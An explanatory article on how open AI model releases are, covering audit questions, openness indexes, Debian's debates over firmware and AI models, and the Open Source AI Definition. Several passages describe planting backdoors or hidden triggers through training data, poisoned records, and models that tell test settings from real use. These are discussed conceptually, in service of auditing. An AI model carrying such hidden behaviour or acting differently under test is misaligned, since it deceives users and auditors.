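# Openness in AI model releases that withhold data, code or training recipes

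## What a model release contains and what an audit asks of it

A large language model is a program that produces text. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the program predicts text well. Many developers now publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model on their own machines. Developers and journalists often call such a model "open" or "open source", but the developer has usually withheld some or all of the training text, the training code, and the training recipe (the settings, the data mixture, the order of the stages and the methods). A model with downloadable weights is an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds, and a fully open model also comes with its data, code and recipe.

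Free-software developers argued about incomplete releases long before language models existed. Hardware makers gave them firmware only as machine-readable files, and outsiders could not rebuild some programs from source. With AI models, the argument also concerns safety, because people outside the developer want to know whether a model is safe to use, and what they can find out depends on which parts of the release they have.

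### What each stage of training leaves behind

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international bodies, describes the making of a model as a series of stages that overlap in practice. In the first stage, developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates, and filter for quality, privacy and harmful content. That leaves them with the filtered data, the filtering code and, if they kept one, a record of which sources they used and in what proportions. The report says that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against later malicious retraining as defences that developers add after training. To check that a developer removed those examples, an outsider needs the filtering code or the filtered data.

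In the next stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over billions or trillions of examples, and the training code repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer ends up with the training code, the settings, logs of how the error fell and where the run crashed and restarted, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The model at the end of pretraining, called the base model, can continue a piece of text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

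Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. When the rewards are based on human preferences, developers commonly train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will like, and use its scores as rewards. When a right answer exists, as in mathematics or coding, an automatic checker can score the output instead. Developers may also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The stronger model then becomes part of the new model's lineage, which is the set of earlier models it was built from or fine-tuned from, or whose outputs it was trained on. A developer therefore finishes post-training with example conversations, preference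 data, reward models, practice tasks with their checkers, and the final weights.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and evaluation until they are satisfied with the results. They could publish the test questions, the testing code, the model's raw answers and the scores, including scores from versions that did badly.

Someone who downloads a model's final weights gets only one of the things produced in building it. They also don't get the product the public may know, which includes other software, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. An audit of downloaded weights therefore examines the model without that software.

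### Three ideas from software

A binary blob is a compiled program file released without its source code. Users can run it and, with effort, reverse-engineer it, but they cannot read the original source or change it and rebuild the program. Model weights released alone are the closest equivalent in AI, and the missing source is the training data and training code.

The comparison between weights and a binary blob is loose, because people can modify weights far more easily, through further training. People also disagree about what a model's "source" is. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), two language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, note that some take it to be the training code, while others consider the data just as crucial. They call the weights "the most inscrutable component".

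A reproducible build lets anyone produce an identical file, bit for bit, from the same source, tools and instructions. They can then compare hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file, which change if the file changes) to confirm that the file on offer came from the published source. A model release lacks the complete training recipe needed for the same check, including the order of the data, the random starting numbers and the software versions. Even the complete recipe may not be enough, because chips can round the same sums differently. Training is bitwise reproducible if repeating it gives exactly the same weights, even on different hardware.

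A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and where they came from. When someone finds a flaw in one component, anyone with such a list can check whether their software contains it. Model releases usually lack a record of their datasets and lineage, and an SBOM for AI would extend the list to cover them. A developer can publish the list without releasing the components themselves, which makes the idea attractive to companies but limits what an outsider can do with it.

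### The four audit questions

In an outside safety audit, people who do not work for the developer examine a model's behaviour, its causes and its origins. They try to answer four questions.

1. What does the model do? Auditors can get a long way by sending it prompts and reading the replies, and for that they need only access. Weights let them do more of it. They can test the model without the company's filters around it, as many times as they can afford, and see how it behaves after somebody has retrained it to drop its refusals.

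2. Why does it do it? Suppose a model gives evasive answers about one government. The cause might be the web pages in its pretraining data, or a few hundred post-training examples that somebody wrote for the purpose, or an accident of the reward model. If the base model is evasive too, the cause probably lies in pretraining. With the data, an auditor could go and look for the passages responsible, and with checkpoints could find out roughly when the habit appeared.

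3. Does it hide a behaviour that tests did not trigger? A hidden behaviour is one that training put there, that ordinary testing does not show and that the model does not admit to. A model might write sound code for everybody except users who mention a particular company. Nobody can try every prompt, so a clean set of test results leaves this open. Bengio and colleagues add a further difficulty: it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

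4. Did the developer make it the way it says it did? Developers claim, for instance, that they trained a model from scratch, that they removed dangerous biology, or that they used no other company's outputs. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for any of this. Nor does a published dataset settle the matter, because the developer might have trained on something else as well. To be sure, an outsider would need some way of tying the data and code to the weights.

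### How much developers release in 2026

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of release, from nothing to everything.

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | No direct use of the model (Google's Flamingo) |
| Hosted access | Use through one particular application or interface (Midjourney v7) |
| API access to the model | Requests from the user's own programs (Anthropic's Claude 4) |
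| API access to fine-tuning | The same, plus the ability to adapt the model to a task (OpenAI's GPT-5) |
| Open-weight | Weights to download and run (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | All of these, under a licence that limits their use (BigScience's BLOOM) |
| Fully open | Weights, data and code, with no restrictions on use |

The scheme has no level between weights alone and weights, data and code. Releases that fall between the two are common, such as weights published with the base model, a detailed paper or half of the data.

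Complete releases are rare among the best-known models. Mozilla's September survey, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. This requirement is not especially strict, since the Initiative's Open Source AI Definition accepts either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025).

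Mozilla prints its count beside the ten points of the Initiative's older definition, which is for software. That definition covers licences and source code but not training data, so the finding has to rest on the separate AI definition. The count also covers only the sixteen releases that Mozilla considered notable. Mozilla's introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model, so fully open models do exist, but Mozilla did not include any among the sixteen.

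People still use open-weight models heavily. By Mozilla's figures, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that about 200 of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, account for nearly half of all downloads there. A flaw in the withheld data of one of those 200 would reach many users. The Initiative argues that users without the data and code may be unable to audit such systems fully. It has an interest in promoting its own definition of open source AI, but the concentration of downloads matters whether or not one accepts that definition.

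### Two openness indexes

Two public indexes grade releases more finely. The European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld founded, breaks a release into twelve features. Five concern availability: the data and weights of the base model, the data and weights of the model that people use, and the training code. Six concern documentation, such as a scientific paper or a datasheet describing the data, and the last is the licence. The index's editors answer a set question for each feature and link to the evidence so readers can check their answers. For base-model data, they ask whether the developer has comprehensively documented the data sources and made them freely available.

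Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is a good example of a weights-only release. Its entry in the European Open Source AI Index lists the final weights, no base-model weights, and a code repository that contains no code. Both data fields are blank. For Olmo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, the same fields link to a download for every stage. The index's list of 27 August 2026 starts with YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university group, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, and ends with Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton. The index's editors include any model whose provider calls it open, which is why Lumo is listed. When they assessed it in 2025, they found nothing open about it beyond that claim.

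A good mark for data in this index does not guarantee that an auditor can search the data. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for the index's users, distinguishes four things a developer might disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. A list of sources mainly helps people who want to know whether the data includes their work. Someone trying to replicate the model needs the filtering method. The index accepts any one of the four as satisfactory, so two models can both count as "open-data" when only one has data that anyone can search. Blankvoort also warns that developers who build on somebody else's fine-tuned model often claim full openness while leaving the earlier fine-tuning data obscure.

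The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Openness Index in December 2025. A release can earn up to 18 points, which the company rescales to a score out of 100. Six points are for availability, split evenly between access to the weights and the terms of their licence. The other twelve are for transparency, with three each for access to the training data, the data's licence, an explanation of the method, and the training code. The company scores pretraining and post-training data separately and averages the two.

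Artificial Analysis currently gives its top score, 89, to several models, including Olmo 3, Apertus and K2 Think V2. They earn 16 of 18 points and lose the other two only because their data licences require users to credit the source, which does not hinder an audit. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83, or 15 points, because NVIDIA discloses its full data mixture but shares only part of the data. OpenAI's o3 is at the bottom with 6, or one point.

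A release with open weights, a permissive licence and no other disclosure would score 33. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b comes close to that description, with full marks for its weights and licence and zero for data access at both stages in the index's specification. A score of 33 may be too low for a company choosing a model to build on, and it may be too high for an auditor because six of the 18 points reward licence terms, which affect who may reuse a release far more than what anyone can learn from it. The index also averages the marks for the two kinds of data, so a developer that publishes only its pretraining data gets the same access mark as one that publishes only its post-training data, although the difference matters for the "why" question. Neither index has a line for checkpoints or training logs.

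The most open models are also some way behind the strongest. In *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models from November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the company's general capability index with 46, while Tencent's Hy4 scores 35 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 14. None of the four most capable models there is in the top fifteen of the openness ranking, so anyone who wants to audit them has to start from the weights and whatever else their developers published.

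## Debian: firmware blobs and the withdrawn resolution on AI models

Firmware is a program that runs on a device's own processor, such as the chip inside a Wi-Fi card, rather than on the computer's main one. Many devices don't store it permanently, so the operating system has to load it every time the machine starts. Manufacturers usually supply only the compiled file, called a binary blob. Free-software developers object that without the source, nobody outside the company can study what the device does, repair faults after the company stops supporting it, or check properly for back doors, which are a particular concern in network cards.

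Even strict projects differ on which closed code they accept. OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, refuses closed drivers because they would run on the main processor with full access to the machine, but it accepts firmware that stays on the device if the manufacturer allows redistribution. Linux-libre, a version of the Linux kernel from the Free Software Foundation Latin America, removes the blobs and stops drivers from loading any non-free firmware, so a card that needs such firmware doesn't work. Its rule concerns what the project gives its users, so a card with the same firmware stored permanently in its own memory still works, although nobody can inspect that copy either.

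### The 2022 vote on firmware

Debian is a volunteer project that assembles a free operating system, usually around the Linux kernel, from many thousands of packaged programs. In its Social Contract, the project promises to keep that system entirely free, and its members judge each program against the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). One guideline is that a program must come with its source code. Programs that pass can go into "main", the part of the archive that counts as Debian. The project hosts others in side sections such as "non-free" for people who need them.

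Until 2022 Debian's official installer left out non-free firmware, which caused more and more trouble as hardware came to depend on it. During the debate the developer Thorsten Glaser asked whether the installer could include the firmware but leave it switched off. A reply on the project's mailing list (2022) pointed out that users couldn't switch it on if the screen or sound they needed to use the installer depended on that firmware.

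In *Firmware again*, Steve McIntyre (2022) explained that he had started a general resolution, a vote of all Debian developers, to get a clear direction. He favoured a single installer with firmware included because it would mean less work and less confusion for newcomers.

In Debian's *General Resolution* on non-free firmware (2022), developers ranked six proposals and "none of the above", and the winner had to beat every other option head to head. The proposal to keep non-free software out of every official image lost to "none of the above" by 197 votes to 135. The winning proposal, to offer a single installer that includes non-free firmware, beat "none of the above" by 289 to 63, well over the three-to-one majority required to amend the Social Contract. It beat its closest rival, which would have kept a fully free installer alongside the new one, by only 169 to 163.

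Debian developers added a sentence to the Social Contract allowing official installers to include firmware "otherwise not part of the Debian system" where hardware needs it, without claiming that the firmware was free. The resolution also has the installer tell users which firmware it loaded and leave a record on the machine, so owners can see which blobs they have but not what is inside them.

### What counts as source

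The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free-software licence, defines a program's source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". This test stops developers from releasing code that is technically readable but useless in practice. Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer science professor and Debian developer, gives the example of JavaScript that a tool has compressed into an illegible form. Debian requires the original version of any such code in main. The DFSG refer only to "source code", but Debian interprets that term using the GPL's stricter test.

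Neural networks had been entering Debian despite that test for years. GNU Backgammon, a game in Debian since 2001, plays using neural network weights. Andrea Pappacoda, another Debian developer, says in the talk *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)* (2025) that nobody cared for more than twenty years. Russ Allbery, who used to maintain the package, admitted that he hadn't given the missing source much thought (2025). Background notes to the 2025 proposal mention a heated discussion some years earlier, which led to an unofficial machine-learning policy but no binding rule.

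### Zhou's proposal and its rivals

In April 2025 the Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed a general resolution on whether AI models meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). Debian's *General Resolution* on AI models (2025) lists eight developers who seconded him, and the discussion period opened on 21 April. Most of the argument took place on Debian's public mailing lists that April and May, under the heading *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*. The first posted text (2025) covered models under a free licence whose training data was private, proprietary or otherwise unavailable to the public, or whose developer had not released the training program. Zhou proposed that such models do not meet the DFSG and so cannot enter main, the part of Debian's archive reserved for free software. He left open whether "non-free" could take them. Fully open models needed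 no vote because they already qualified.

Zhou had at first written "open source license" in the resolution because, as he explained on the news site LWN (2025), saying that models under a DFSG-compliant licence are not DFSG-compliant looked like a paradox. Another commenter replied that free software already had this paradox, because a developer who publishes a program under the GPL but withholds the source is breaking the GPL. A free licence gives permission to modify, but that permission is of little use if the thing to be modified is missing.

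Zhou's appendix of reasons starts from the GPL test. He concedes that people can fine-tune a downloaded model without the original data, but says they need more than the weights for other changes, such as giving the model a new vocabulary for another language or altering its architecture. He compares training a model to compiling the text editor Emacs. The compiler turns the file emacs.c into a program, and training software turns data into a model, so he considers the data to be the source. He also argues that without the data, outsiders cannot reproduce the model, only the original developer can fix a fault at its root, and nobody else can check whether the developer trained on material it had no right to use.

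He acknowledged a drawback in a further appendix, which predicts that almost no useful model would get into main, although users could still download models from elsewhere.

Two developers wrote rival texts. Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal* (2025) was stricter, and he called its main difference from Zhou's "a hard anti-AI stance (with select exceptions)". For a model to enter main, every work used in training would have to be available for audit under a free licence, and all the training software would have to be in main too. Either Debian would train the model itself while building the package, or others would have to be able to retrain it and get an "effectively identical" result, which did not have to match bit for bit. His third draft gave models already in Debian's 2023 release (bookworm) an extra four years before violations could hold up a release.

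Sam Hartman (2025), in *Proposal Alternative*, took the opposite view, arguing that training is so expensive that the model itself is often the preferred form for changing it. Under his text, a package could qualify with the original data, a base model plus the data for any later fine-tuning, or, in some cases, a model and the tools to train it further. Nothing would count as the preferred form if the software's developer kept a better one private.

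Under that safeguard, the same weights could pass or fail depending on who submits them. If a small project builds a chatbot by fine-tuning weights that a large company published, the weights could pass, because the project never had the company's data and so is hiding nothing. If the company submitted the same weights itself, they might fail, because it does have the data. Hartman's test is reasonable for deciding whether a volunteer has been fair to users, but it doesn't help an auditor, who lacks the data either way.

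Aigars Mahinovs (2025) suggested that Debian endorse the Open Source Initiative's definition, which accepts a detailed description of the data when the data can't be shared. He wanted to treat training data as an intermediate product and the description as the real source. Hartman offered to second the idea, although he preferred further discussion to adopting it.

### Storage, copyright and tampering

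Allbery found Zhou's position the most consistent but doubted that it was workable for Debian. He pointed out (2025) that the data is often enormous, retraining takes a lot of computing power, training usually involves some randomness, and developers may have thrown the data away. In years of patching GNU Backgammon, he had never wanted to change its training data. He also saw why skipping retraining would be a mistake, since Debian could not then be sure that the data it held had produced the model. An auditor trying to confirm that a developer built a model as claimed has the same problem.

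Storage is a bigger problem for some models than for others. Charles Plessy (2025), who packages medical software for Debian, thought that the free-software community would find a way to host the data for the models already in the archive if it really cared. According to Pappacoda's talk, the original data for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was 40 gigabytes, while the largest Debian package is 1 gigabyte. TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for training very small models, is about 2 gigabytes. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to retraining GPT-2's smallest version, but Pappacoda concluded that Debian cannot currently retrain large language models.

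Keeping the training data on third-party servers would save space, but Zacchiroli asked what Debian would do with a package in main if that data disappeared. He also expected a ban to backfire, because maintainers would patch programs to download the excluded models on first use. Users would get the same models with worse security, and people content to fine-tune the models would no longer find them in the archive.

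Licensing was another difficulty. Zacchiroli had looked into GNU Backgammon and reported that the training program was said to be available under the GPL, and the data was said to be available but without a licence. Records of backgammon games probably aren't copyrightable, so the data may not need a licence. But Debian's reviewers are used to approving licences that each cover many packages, and here they would have to judge each dataset separately.

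The copyright argument was fiercer over language models. Mahinovs held that training creates a legal break, so that a model derives from the training software and not from the training data. Wouter Verhelst (2025) replied that models are derivative works because they can often reproduce copyrighted works almost word for word. Glaser compared training to lossy compression and took the idea furthest, arguing that if output also derives from the training data, code written with an AI assistant can be no freer than the assistant. The LWN commenter geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, thought this hugely impractical because Debian would have to police how developers write all its software, and warned against committing the project to a legal view that no court had yet taken.

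The copyright dispute matters less to a safety audit than it did to Debian. However the law is settled, anyone who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book or body of code has to see the data, or try to extract the text from the model and draw conclusions from the output.

In a long message after the withdrawal, Allbery noted that researchers had already shown how to plant a back door in a language model by controlling a small part of its training data. He expected companies to have commercial motives for tampering as well, such as building in a bias towards the products of whoever pays. He wrote that such tampering would never be easy to find, but that having the data makes it possible, while without the data the search becomes reverse engineering. Zhou thought most people were assuming good faith on the part of model makers. He planned to plant a back door in a toy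 network on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, using only software and data already in main. He would then ask the people who call weights the preferred form for modification to repair the network by editing the numbers.

It was a good challenge, but neither man offered evidence on how often a search of the data would find a back door. A dishonest developer could also leave the incriminating examples out of the data it publishes. Only retraining from the published data would expose the omission, and even then Glaser's standard might not be enough, because two models could look effectively identical to experts and still respond differently to the one rare phrase that triggers the back door.

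### The withdrawal, and what has happened since

Zhou withdrew his proposal on 8 May 2025, before any vote. In his message, *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he wrote that the community was underprepared. He thought people with other views had had too little time to write alternatives, and that a ballot without those alternatives would produce a less convincing result. Voters also didn't know what the rule would do in practice, so he proposed scanning Debian's whole archive for files that might be models, with volunteers checking the doubtful ones if needed.

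Hartman's text had not attracted enough seconds, and he withdrew it the same day. He apologised to Zhou that the rest of the project had not been ready. Allbery agreed with the decision and said he was among those who had not thought the matter through. Zhou replied (2025) that there was "not a single trace" of giving up in his mind.

Debian had still not voted on models by late July 2026, though Glaser had resubmitted his counter-proposal in February. Since the start of 2026, a separate licensing team has checked new packages against the DFSG, promising to cite the specific rule behind every rejection. With no resolution to apply, the team has to interpret the guidelines itself when a model arrives. The backgammon weights have stayed where they were. A package index shows the game's data package in a "main" directory with a date of April 2026, and the description in PureOS, a system derived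 from Debian, confirms that the package contains neural network weights.

In August 2026, Debian did vote on a different AI question, whether contributors may use AI tools in their work on Debian. Of eight proposals, developers chose "Responsible Use of Generative AI", which neither endorses nor prohibits the tools and holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit. Debian's *General Resolution* on LLM usage (2026) doesn't settle whether a model without its data can enter main. Even the losing proposal for a complete ban explicitly excluded AI-related software. Afterwards, one participant quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides* wanted the next discussion to separate local models from cloud models, because people can better control the training data and "the Freeness of the thing" with local ones.

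### Source or binary?

The comparison with firmware is only partly accurate. The table shows what an owner can do in each case, assuming the licence permits it.

| | Firmware blob | Weights alone | Weights, data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Yes, on the device it was made for | Yes, on any machine with enough memory | Yes |
| Inspect | Disassemble the instructions and trace them, with effort | Try any prompt, and measure the model's internal activity | The same, and search the training text |
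| Adapt | Patch the machine code, unless the device accepts only files the maker has signed | Fine-tune it on new examples | Change anything, including vocabulary and architecture |
| Remove something learned in pretraining | No close equivalent; cut out the routine responsible, if found | Train against it, and perhaps leave traces | Delete the passages and retrain, at full cost |
| Rebuild | No | No | Yes in principle, though an exact match needs special care |

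Firmware blobs and model weights are opaque in different ways. A patient engineer can read firmware because each machine instruction has a definite meaning, whereas a single weight has no such meaning by itself. However, people can fine-tune a model without understanding it.

An auditor can learn far more about what a model does from its weights than about what firmware does from a blob. Weights also help somewhat in finding hidden behaviours, because the auditor can search inside the model as well as prompt it. The other two audit questions, where a behaviour came from and whether the developer built the model as it says, remain about as hard to answer as they are for firmware. Zhou adds that a developer who fixes a security fault can only issue different weights, and nobody else can understand what changed.

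People who regard weights as source have a good argument from practice. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form for modifying a work, and cost affects what people prefer. Almost everyone who adapts a published model trains it further, as developers do when they turn a base model into an assistant. Hartman doubts that people would start from the original data even if they had it. He likens modifying weights to working in Smalltalk, a programming system whose users alter a running environment and save its state. He also compares small add-on files of weight changes to the patch files that the DFSG already allow. The LWN commenter kleptog (2025) argued that weights contain everything there is about a model, whereas an ordinary binary is good only for running. Matthew Vernon (2025) asked in what sense the old data is anybody's preferred form if GNU Backgammon's developers would start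 afresh whenever they needed a new network.

The best argument that weights are compiled output is that an automated process makes them from material people can read, and some changes are possible only by going back to that material. Allbery (2025) compared fine-tuning to using a software library. Programmers often build on libraries and rarely alter them, but Debian would not ship its standard C library without source, because occasionally somebody needs to change it. He was also wary of his own side's temptation to reject this view. Treating data as source is so inconvenient that he found any theory excusing Debian from it "appealingly convenient".

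Hartman is probably right about most modifications, and Zhou and Allbery are right about the deepest ones. Zacchiroli proposed accepting that a model may be the first kind of work with more than one source, each preferred by different people for different changes. He still thought it indisputable that the most general changes need the full data and training pipeline.

The GPL defines source as the preferred form for modifying a work. This is a problem for auditors, because that form need not explain the work. An engineer can fine-tune an unwanted behavior out of a model without learning which stage of training caused it or what else the model learned from the same examples. Allbery's definition of source is broader and suits an audit better, because he also wants source to be auditable and to show people how the software came to be the way it is. Weights don't meet that definition, even if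 everyone prefers to modify them.

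## The Open Source AI Definition and its rule on training data

In 2022, before Debian's developers did, the Open Source Initiative took up the question of what counts as a model's source. It released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, six months before Zhou's proposal. The definition starts from the same "preferred form" test but is more lenient, because a developer can withhold some training data and still call the model open source, as long as it describes that data thoroughly. Zhou and Zacchiroli were both in one of the working groups that prepared the text, and Zacchiroli endorsed the result.

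### What version 1.0 requires

Under the Open Source Initiative's text, an AI system is open source if anyone can use, study, modify and share it without asking permission. The developer has to supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The code must include the training settings and show in full how the developer processed and filtered the data. The data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It has three parts:

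1. A complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer can't share: where it came from, what it contains, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.
2. A list of the publicly available data and where to find it.
3. A list of the data that anyone can get from third parties, and where, even if they charge for it.

An outsider can use the two lists to collect the data they cover. For data that the developer can't share, the outsider gets only the description. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a hospital, which should be able to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

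The Initiative tightened this wording late in the process. The first release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* required only a "detailed" description, and developers had to explain their data cleaning but not their filtering. Requiring them to explain filtering helps auditors, because developers often say they filtered out dangerous material.

Checkpoints are optional under the Definition, which mentions them only as something a developer might include. The Open Source Initiative's comparison of open weights with open source AI lists them as "nice to have". Since the base model is itself a checkpoint, a developer can apparently leave it out too.

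It is less clear whether a developer must share data that it could legally share. Version 1.0 requires only the description and the lists. In its FAQ, however, the Open Source Initiative divides training data into four classes (open, public, obtainable and unshareable) and says developers must share the open class, meaning data that anyone may copy and pass on. Neither text settles whether a company must share a dataset that it owns outright but would rather keep secret. The Initiative describes unshareable data as data that developers can't share "for explainable reasons", and gives personal information as its example.

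### Why the Initiative allowed withheld data

Most of the reasons the definition doesn't require developers to release all their training data are legal. Patients may let developers train on their medical records without agreeing to have the records published. Copyright law also often treats training and redistribution differently. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of EU law, which lets developers train on some copyrighted material but not redistribute it. The rules also vary by country. Italy asserts a state copyright over Michelangelo's *David*, so images of it that are free to share in one country may not be in another. Indigenous communities protect some of their knowledge through arrangements that don't fit open licences. Almost any large dataset also contains some copyrighted work by accident, and the Initiative didn't want a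 model to lose its open source status over one such discovery.

The Open Source Initiative also had a strategic reason for not requiring developers to publish all their training data. It argued that limiting open source developers to data they were free to publish would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers trained on everything else.

The rule grew out of a vote in February 2024. According to the Open Source Initiative's account, four groups of volunteers each studied one system (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV) and voted on which parts people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. They rated training code and weights as required, data-processing code as "likely required" and training datasets as "maybe required". The groups had 32 listed members, and two of the eight in the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, which makes Llama.

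The organisers drew a line between "likely" and "maybe", which they described as arbitrary, and then tested it on real models. They wanted a rule without a dataset requirement to admit Pythia, a research model whose training data faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2, which it did. This is a sensible way to check a draft, but it means the organisers judged the rule partly by whether it gave the results they already expected.

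### Objections and replies

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024) called the Definition "terrible". He argued, as Zhou later did at Debian, that training data is a model's source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. He suspected that companies wanting both secrecy and the open source label had co-opted the Initiative. He accepted that some medical data can't be shared, but proposed calling models trained on it "open weights".

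The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison with source code. People write the Linux kernel and can read it and reliably rebuild it, whereas a model picks up its behaviour during training in ways that even its makers can't fully predict or repeat. The Initiative adds, as Hartman later did, that people who modify models don't necessarily go back to the training data. But it concedes that the data is important for studying a model, as auditors do, and study is one of the freedoms the Definition is supposed to guarantee.

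Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, replied in the comments under Schneier's post. He denied that the Definition allows secret data, arguing that developers must release everything they can legally share, and said that Meta vehemently opposed the Definition. Meta's opposition counts against the idea that industry as a whole had captured the process. But Maffulli's claim about the data goes further than the Definition's wording.

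Schneier's alternative label also has a problem, because it would put a medical model with complete code and a careful account of its data in the same category as a model released only as weights.

In the Initiative's forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, a participant imagined losing every compiled copy of the database program PostgreSQL and every copy of Llama's weights. Anyone could rebuild PostgreSQL from source, but nobody could rebuild Llama's weights without the data and code. If a model meets the Definition but was trained on unshareable data, outsiders could build a similar model but not the same one.

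Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free-software projects, objected to the definition's content and timing in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (Kühn, 2024). He complained that the public can't reproduce a model if the developer is allowed to withhold the training set. He pointed out that the original open source definition came at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs such as the GNU C Compiler, whereas in 2024 the Initiative had only a few language models to look at, which biased it towards accepting whatever the first developers had done. He also asked where the novelists, painters and musicians had been while others decided how models could use their work.

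He wanted the Initiative to relabel the text as "recommendations", and planned to stand for its board on that issue alone. He worried that once organisations relied on version 1.0, the Initiative would find it nearly impossible to withdraw the label from models that already had it. He considered freely licensed public data the ideal but wasn't certain the rule should require it, and he expected that working out the right rule would take at least a decade.

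On timing, the Open Source Initiative says it had proposed a slower process, ending in 2025, but the partners it consulted unanimously objected. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning and that EU regulators would define it without them. On reproducibility, it compares its rule with the older definition for software, which makes reproducible builds possible without requiring them. The comparison fails when a developer withholds data. Volunteers can make a free program's build reproducible years after its release because they have all the source, but they can't do the same for a model if part of its data is missing.

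Kühn also reports that the Initiative saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. A supporter quoted in the Open Source Initiative's release announcement warned that an "ideologically pristine" standard could backfire. However, the OLMo models could have met a rule requiring full training data, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes theirs. Fewer systems would have qualified under such a rule, and Pythia might have been excluded.

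The forum thread *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI?* contains a more practical complaint. Once the Initiative approves a software licence, thousands of projects can use it, but someone has to judge each model separately to decide whether the information about its training data is "sufficiently detailed" and whether a new system would be "substantially equivalent". The Initiative answers that "skilled person" is an established legal idea, but it declines to review individual models, so no one is responsible for deciding whether a data description is good enough.

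### One imagined model, released in three ways

Suppose a hospital group trains a model to summarise patient notes. The training data are web pages, articles licensed from a medical publisher, and the group's own patient records. Outsiders notice that the model's summaries understate pain reported by women.

If the group publishes only the weights, the model doesn't meet the Definition, whatever its licence. Auditors can still measure the fault by running as many test notes through the model as they like. They can't find out why it happens, because the cause could lie in the web pages, the articles or the records, and they have none of these. They can search the weights for hidden behaviours with some hope of success, but they can't check the group's account of how it built the model.

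If the group adds all its code, a full description of the patient records, and lists of the web pages and articles, the model meets the definition. Auditors can download the web pages, buy the articles and search both. If they find nothing, the records are the likely source, but the group may not have described the pattern there because it may never have noticed it. The auditors could train an equivalent model on another hospital's records and see whether it has the same fault. The result would be suggestive at best, because the other hospital's doctors may write in the same way, and two training runs can differ by chance.

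The description is even less help with a hidden behaviour. If a member of staff had planted examples in the records, an honest group wouldn't know to mention them, and a dishonest one would leave them out. The Open Source Initiative says the Definition lets developers who build on a model check for poisoned data, but here they could check only the web pages and articles. Auditors also couldn't confirm how the group made the model. They could check whether the code fits the description, but "substantially equivalent" is about as loose as the "effectively identical" result in Glaser's proposal to Debian.

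Finally, suppose every patient had consented and the group published all its training data. The model again meets the Definition and gets the same label. Auditors can read the records, look for the notes behind the fault, and search for planted examples. But unless the group chose to release checkpoints, auditors would have to retrain the model to see when the fault appeared. They also can't rule out that the group left out some records, because the Definition doesn't require developers to make training exactly repeatable.

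### Models that pass, and changes since 2024

In May 2024 volunteers began using drafts of the Definition to check thirteen systems that their makers called open. According to the Open Source Initiative, the models that passed were Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI, OLMo, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, which certified its own models. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Most of the volunteers never finished their reviews because they couldn't find the documentation they needed.

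The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (September 2026) still uses Olmo as its example, describing an experiment that only a full release allows. Researchers put new information into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it. Approved licences are much more common than full releases. Half of the ten most-used open models in Mozilla's survey had an approved licence in 2026, but the Initiative cautions that this doesn't mean they meet the Definition.

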